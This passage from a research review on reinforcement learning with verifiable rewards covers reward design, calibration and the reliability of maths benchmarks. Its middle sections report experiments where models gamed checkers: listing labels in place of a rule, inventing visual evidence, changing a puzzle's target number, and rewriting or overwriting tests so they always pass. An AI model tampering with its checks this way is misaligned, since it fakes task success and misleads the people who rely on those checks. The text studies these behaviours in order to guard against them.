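With four options, a model that can hardly ever solve the problem still guesses the answer a quarter of the time, so the problem seems to be of medium difficulty. A filter for pass rates between 20% and 80% would keep it, and MaxRL would give it little extra weight. Sound reasoning still becomes more common on average, because it succeeds every time and guessing does not. By Rad and colleagues' formula, however, the increase is about six times slower than it would be if the model could not guess the answer. The simplest remedy is to remove the options and ask for the answer itself.

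Models can also find shortcuts that work better than guessing. Gupta and Joshi describe an inductive logic test in which a model should find a general rule that explains how a set of examples is labelled. The checker tested only whether the model's answer gave the right labels. After RLVR, models listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

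Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, show a model answering a chart question correctly but inventing visual details to support its answer. Rewarding the evidence as well requires a reliable way to check it. In a task about when to answer risky questions about images, they rewarded a 2-billion-parameter model for matching keywords in a reference answer. A much larger judge model classified 25.5% of the trained model's outputs as exploiting the reward. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence to the reward raised this to 27.7%. Exploitation fell on chart questions, where a judge model checked the evidence instead.

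Scoring the reasoning steps with a learned model has similar problems. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained from such a model. Formal proof checkers avoid this problem, but they can't verify that the formal statement matches the intended question, and a mistranslated theorem may be trivial to prove.

### When cheating is easier than the task

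Some tasks let the model tamper with the check itself. Suppose it tries to cheat in a share x of its responses. Cheating succeeds with probability c and honest work with probability h. In a policy with one adjustable score for cheating, REINFORCE changes that score at a rate proportional to

x(1−x)(c − h).

Cheating therefore spreads whenever it succeeds more often than honest work, however rare it is at first. A cheat that works 5% of the time would die out on a problem the model solves honestly half the time, but would spread on one it solves honestly 1% of the time. How fast cheating spreads also depends on how common it is at the start. If the model cheats in 1% of its responses and the cheat always works, cheats make up about 2% of accepted responses when honest attempts succeed 50% of the time, and about half when honest attempts succeed 1% of the time.

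Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task to measure how often a model earns the reward without solving the puzzle it was given. The model receives one file with an arithmetic puzzle and another with the code that tests its solution, and it can edit both. Training rewards any response that passes the test, while a separate check that the model never sees records whether the model solved the original puzzle.

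Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone. One, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ended up cheating about 60% of the time by changing the puzzle's target number to match a sum it could compute. The other six improved at the real task.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and trained them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it had occasionally cheated. The researchers had filtered its solutions by whether they passed the test, so the cheats stayed in and made up 1.2% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way cheated in up to 96% of its responses by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all after the same training, so the outcome also depends on the model.

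In another experiment, Wu and Tang let models overwrite the program that evaluated their code. Gupta and Joshi report that a small model, Phi-4-mini, cheated in 99.9% of its responses by the end and solved only 1.2% of the problems. The policy stopped trying to cheat after early attempts failed, but later tried again and succeeded. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned rewards. The cheating rate fell to 24.9% and the success rate rose to 12.0% when training reduced the advantage of responses whose internal activations resembled those of a shortcut.

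Catching cheats during training is a difficult way to discourage cheating on hard prompts. If honest attempts succeed 1% of the time and a detected cheat earns 0, a monitor has to catch more than 99% of cheats before honest attempts earn more on average. If a detected cheat earns −1, catching about half is enough. Keeping the tests out of the model's reach is safer. In a study of models that use software tools, which Gupta and Joshi also cite, securing the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task success rate.

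### When there is no single right answer

A large reward gap removes nearly all probability from responses that the verifier marks incorrect. This works when the task is to sum the primes below 20, because nobody wants an answer other than 77. But suppose 60% of readers prefer one opening for a story, 40% prefer another, and the reference model writes both equally often. A ratio Δ/β of 0.41 gives a target with the same 60–40 split, but a ratio of 4.6 gives the first opening 99% of the probability, even though 40% of readers prefer the other.

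Turning quality into pass or fail also discards information. If every essay that scores at least 7 out of 10 gets a reward of 1, a 9 is rewarded no more than a 7, and an essay that scores 6.9 gets the same reward as gibberish. A better judge doesn't solve this if the criteria are incomplete. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained a model against rubrics with a strong judge. Judges comparing the responses without the rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

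Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, change the task instead. They show the model existing pairs of preferred and rejected responses, in random order, and ask which is better, so that a program can check the choice. They then test whether learning to choose well also makes the model write better.

On a 14-billion-parameter model, the method scored an average of 3.29 points higher than reinforcement learning with a reward model across seven benchmarks of open-ended tasks, using the same amount of data and computing time. But responses became much shorter when Zhang and colleagues trained on the choices alone, so they added ordinary reward-model training on a small set of prompts, with a weight of 0.1. The gain therefore comes from the combination, and the method still needs a reward model.

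Recasting the task as a choice between two responses nearly eliminates all-wrong groups, because a random choice is right half the time, but it also rewards correct guesses. If the model can tell which response is better in 20% of cases and guesses in the rest, it is right 60% of the time, and only a third of its correct choices reflect any judgement. The "correct" option is also still an opinion, and a 0/1 reward treats a narrow preference between two good stories the same as an obvious one.

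### Confidence needs its own reward

Rewarding only correctness gives the model no incentive to report its uncertainty accurately. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the stated confidence is 60% or 99%. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during GRPO training on maths problems. On AIME 2024, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence, measured only in cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

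Adding a confidence term to the correctness reward can lower accuracy, as it did in Yu and colleagues' experiments with consistency bonuses. Ma and colleagues trace this to a conflict between gradients. Confident responses tend to be correct more often than hesitant ones, so making correct responses more likely also raises average confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model means lowering its confidence. They prove that the accuracy and calibration updates for such a model point in partly opposite directions. They hold accuracy fixed when computing the calibration update, so the proof omits the effect of rising accuracy, which also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

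Their repair, DCPO, has the model state its confidence after its answer and trains the two parts separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness, and the confidence tokens for matching a mixture of the response's own correctness score (0 or 1) and the group's pass rate, K/N. The pass rate is a steadier measure of the prompt's difficulty than a single score. Across five maths benchmarks, DCPO's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model, and its accuracy matched GRPO's. Two methods that combined correctness and calibration in one objective were 3 to 4 points less accurate.

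When successes are rare, the two parts of the confidence target, the group's pass rate and the individual verdict, differ widely for a correct response. If one response in 16 is correct, the pass rate pulls all 16 confidence statements towards 6%, and only the individual verdict gives the correct response a higher target than the others.

The confidence reward also relies on the verifier. If 1% of responses to a prompt are correct, the verifier from the start of this section would pass about 3%, and well-trained confidence would settle near that higher rate. A model that had learned to rewrite its tests would learn to report near-certainty.

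## What do reasoning benchmarks show?

Researchers judge nearly all of these training methods on a handful of public test sets, mostly in mathematics, and many of the reported gains are only a few points. A gain this small can come from better reasoning, but also from luck in sampling or test problems the model has already seen.

### What the tests contain

| Benchmark | Contents | Problems | Standard error of a score near 50% |
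|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 1.4 points |
| MATH-500 | Competition problems from the larger MATH set | 500 | 2.2 points |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025 | 279 | 3.0 points |
| Minerva | Maths and physics problems, many with free-form answers | 272 | 3.0 points |
| AMC 2023 | An American school competition | 40 | 7.9 points |
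| AIME, one year | A harder competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999 | 30 | 9.1 points |

The last column is √(0.25/n) for n problems with one response each. Some researchers use an AMC set with 83 problems, so two scores labeled AMC are not always comparable.

Reward-design papers mostly train models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated many such models under one setup. A Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion parameters scored 64.6% on MATH-500, 3.3% on AIME 2024 and 0% on AIME 2025. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 94.1%, 52.3% and 39.0%. The much larger R1-Zero had already reached 77.9% on AIME 2024, and the best current models solve nearly every AIME problem. When a method raises a small model's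 AIME score from 10% to 15%, the gain is on problems that no longer challenge the strongest models. It is an extrapolation to assume that the method would also help those models with problems they rarely solve.

### Does training add ability?

If RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should beat its starting model even when both get hundreds of attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. For mathematics, it mainly uses Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which another group had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. It samples 128 responses per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

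The trained models solved more problems than the starting models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The pattern was similar for maths problems with images and for programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

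Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested the model on 821 others:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
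| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, and pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than 4 points. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, which means that training did not achieve its goal.

Yue and colleagues make the stronger claim that a trained model's ability is bounded by that of its starting model. As evidence, they show that the starting model gives high probability to the trained model's responses, although they checked this on only two AIME problems. They also found that distillation, here supervised training on R1's solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve, while RLVR did not. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw no consistent loss of coverage in the models they tested, but they stopped at ten attempts. Even within that range, one trained model, DeepScaleR, led its starting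 model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points at one attempt but by only 0.2 at ten.

### Right answers at large k

The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is to reach a correct answer by luck. A program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would guess the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of AIME problems. To limit this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that looked guessable, and the curves for the remaining 18 followed the same pattern. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The starting model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

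Even a careful reader can miss errors. Yue and colleagues print one of the starting model's AIME responses as an example of correct reasoning. The problem gives the number of people in a town who own each of four items and asks how many own all four. The solution requires subtracting 905 from the sum of the four numbers, 2,024. The model instead subtracts 805 from 1,924. Both numbers are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the model gets the right answer, 73.

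In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to pass@k because it counts correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, requires both to be correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter model from *DAPO* with its starting model, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. By ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up, as Yue and colleagues would predict. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

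This is good evidence that pass@k overstates starting models' ability on AIME, but it comes from only one trained model. The judge also makes mistakes, which Wen and colleagues tried to limit by having it assess each response several times. It may favor the trained model's fuller explanations over equally sound but terser solutions.

Another reply is that the runs were too short or too narrow. Wen and colleagues cite ProRL, which reports new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also some loss in pass@k, and AceReason-Nemotron, which reports significant gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024. More training alone is not enough, since pass@256 fell steadily in Yue and colleagues' longer run on a fixed set of problems.

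Averages can also hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tracks the problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during ordinary training, but the model stopped solving other problems, which increasingly offset the gain. Some of these changes would occur without any training. If a model has a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts.

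*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides. The chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts, but at 98% per step it succeeds 36% of the time. Practice on easier problems can therefore help a model solve hard ones by making individual steps more reliable, even if it learns no new kind of step.

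On the other side, *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) proves that GRPO only reweights the starting model's distribution and concludes that it cannot discover completely novel solutions. But a language model gives every response some probability, so reweighting could in principle lead to any solution. Sampling sets a tighter limit in practice. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that training has nothing to reinforce on a problem if it never samples a correct response.

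The dispute is therefore partly about words. A rise from one in 70,000 to one in three is a reweighting, but it is also a new ability for anyone limited to 1,000 attempts. The claim that ordinary GRPO on a fixed set of problems tends to reduce coverage at large k is better supported. This loss is not inevitable, since models trained with MaxRL or with α-DPG at low α had higher coverage than their starting models in most of the developers' tests.

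### How much of a score is noise?

On 30 AIME problems with one response each, a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 points. If the errors of two models are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 13 points. One model would then have to solve about eight more problems than the other for the difference to be unlikely to arise by chance.

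Drawing more responses per problem removes only part of this noise. The rest comes from which problems are in the set, and only adding more problems reduces it. For example, if a model always solves half of all AIME-style problems and never solves the other half, its score on a given set of 30 never changes, but its score on another set would typically be several points higher or lower.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and for models trained from it with RL, the standard deviation between runs on AIME 2024 was 3 to 8 points. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points, and changing the sampling temperature changed it by up to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks, which cuts the sampling noise to about a third.

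They then tested published models again under these rules. Some of the results were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled model, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS3, trained from it | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| DeepScaleR, trained from it | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Oat-Zero, trained from it | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
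| LIMR, trained from it | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models disappeared in the new tests. Of the models trained from the distilled one, only DeepScaleR improved robustly. Reinforcement learning clearly helped the Qwen base model on MATH-500, but Qwen's ordinary instruction tuning helped it more. The gains of Oat-Zero and LIMR on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025.

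Training also adds noise, because two runs of the same method with different random seeds produce different models. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports three GRPO runs at each of two model sizes. When scores were averaged over six maths benchmarks, with 32 responses per problem, the standard deviation between runs was under half a point. The paper's method, VEPO, beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in every matched pair of runs, so averaging over this many benchmarks and responses can make a gain of that size detectable.

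A detectable gain can still be credited to the wrong cause. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, changing one optimiser setting raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy by nearly 2 points. A team that tunes its new method more thoroughly than its baseline could accidentally produce a gain of the same size. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar problem in older reinforcement-learning research, where several well-known improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed once researchers accounted for statistical uncertainty.

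### Test problems in the training data

AIME 2024 was public before many of these models finished training, and AIME 2025 was not. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether models had seen benchmark problems by showing them only the beginning of each one. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the MATH-500 question word for word and solved it. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text:

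| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

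A gain on a contaminated benchmark can still be valid, because the starting model has also seen the problems. But training may raise the score by making the model recall answers more reliably. This could explain why Oat-Zero and LIMR improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

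Prompt format is another source of apparent progress. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 when they wrapped each problem in the model's official chat template. Most of its gain from reinforcement learning only restored the performance it already had without the template.

### When random rewards raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give the clearest reason to be cautious about Qwen results. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding a common wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding responses at random by 21.4, and rewarding any boxed answer by 13.8. On AIME 2025, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo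 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the uninformative rewards.

In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping. Without clipping, a random reward should have no effect on average, since every response has the same expected advantage. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches its upper limit at 0.12, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore cuts off increases for unlikely tokens more often, so the policy shifts towards what it already tends to do.

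Before training with the spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. It answered correctly 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training raised the share of responses with code from 65% to about 90% or more. A model without such a useful habit has less to gain from the same kind of shift.

Wu and colleagues favour memorisation as the explanation. They repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. Rewarding correct answers helped, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers hurt performance. These results count against the idea that a model strong in mathematics improves under any reward. They are weaker evidence on whether the explanation is memory or habit, because long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH-500 problems in other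 ways besides being new.

The effect also occurs in models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from shortly before its developers changed the training data and one from shortly after, and trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so the effect depends on what the model has already learned, not only on the responses it is given.

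A 20-point gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model is therefore weak evidence for a reward design unless there is a control run with random rewards. Comparing two objectives on the same Qwen model is more reliable, because both runs can benefit from the drift. But objectives that clip differently or take larger steps may drift at different speeds, which could still skew the comparison.

### Comparing objectives under one setup

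Developers of a new method have an incentive to tune it more carefully than its rivals. A few comparisons come from researchers with no method of their own to promote. Yue and colleagues ran six algorithms on their Omni-MATH problems, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. RLOO is REINFORCE with the other responses' average reward as the baseline. ReMax uses the reward of the model's most likely response as the baseline, and Reinforce++ standardises advantages over the whole batch.

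| Algorithm | Training problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| PPO | 27.2% | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% |
| RLOO | 28.6% | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.2% | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| ReMax | 24.4% | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% |
| DAPO | 31.4% | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% |

All six methods improved pass@1 greatly, and the differences among them were small. DAPO led on the training problems but needed three to six times as many responses per batch, and its lead disappeared on the test problems. RLOO beat GRPO by 3 points on the test problems but by only 0.6 on MATH-500. The paper mentions no repeated runs, so even the 3-point gap may not be reliable.

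*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, all trained on GSM8K, and also compared 20 versions of DPO. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared standard GRPO with versions that learned only from correct or only from incorrect responses. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) and *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) each compared algorithms to check a choice made for research with a different purpose.

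| Source | Task and model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li | GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters, three runs each | GRPO variant 58.0%, supervised training 54.4%, DPO on fixed pairs 49.1% |
| Li | GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters, 20 versions of DPO, five runs each | None significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO 11.5 points worse |
| Li | GSM8K, 7 billion parameters | SimPO 85.8%, DPO 83.9%, supervised training 76.4% |
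| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Science questions, 8 or 1,024 training examples | Similar pass@1 from correct responses, incorrect responses or both |
| *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* | Locating items on a computer screen | RLOO 65.7%, GRPO 65.3% |
| *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* | Small-scale reasoning experiments | PPO comparable to GRPO |

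SimPO, a version of DPO that drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length, went from last place to first as the model grew, which is a reason for caution about any ranking based on one small model. The scores also depended on formatting. Li's 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% when answers had to follow a strict format and 62.9% when they did not. On MATH, which the 1.5-billion-parameter models had not been trained on, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other, less than the standard error of a single score.

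Li's study also has weaknesses. A software bug made supposedly independent runs identical, and Li repeated only some of them after fixing it. Two of the three reinforcement-learning losses did badly, with one ending at 5.2%, which suggests that the shared settings did not suit every method. No reinforcement-learning run used a model larger than 1.5 billion parameters.

No difference between objectives in these studies has held up with compute equalized, training runs repeated and more than one model family tested. The advantage of fresh responses over fixed preference pairs comes closest, appearing in Li's repeated Qwen runs and in Lanchantin and colleagues' Llama runs, but generating the responses takes extra compute. The ranking of GRPO, PPO and RLOO changes from one test to the next, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises expecting only a modest difference between RLOO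 and GRPO. Zhu and colleagues found that learning from mistakes alone works especially well, but on science questions, learning from successes worked about as well.

Coverage at large k has fallen in both Qwen and Llama models and on several kinds of task, so the fall is unlikely to be specific to one setup. But it depends on how long training lasts. In the comparison of six algorithms, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ had lost no coverage on the test problems.

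None of these independent comparisons includes MaxRL or TPO. The closest to an outside test of MaxRL are the experiments on LPO, which used MaxRL as a baseline. In those experiments, MaxRL beat GRPO at pass@k but trailed Dr. GRPO.
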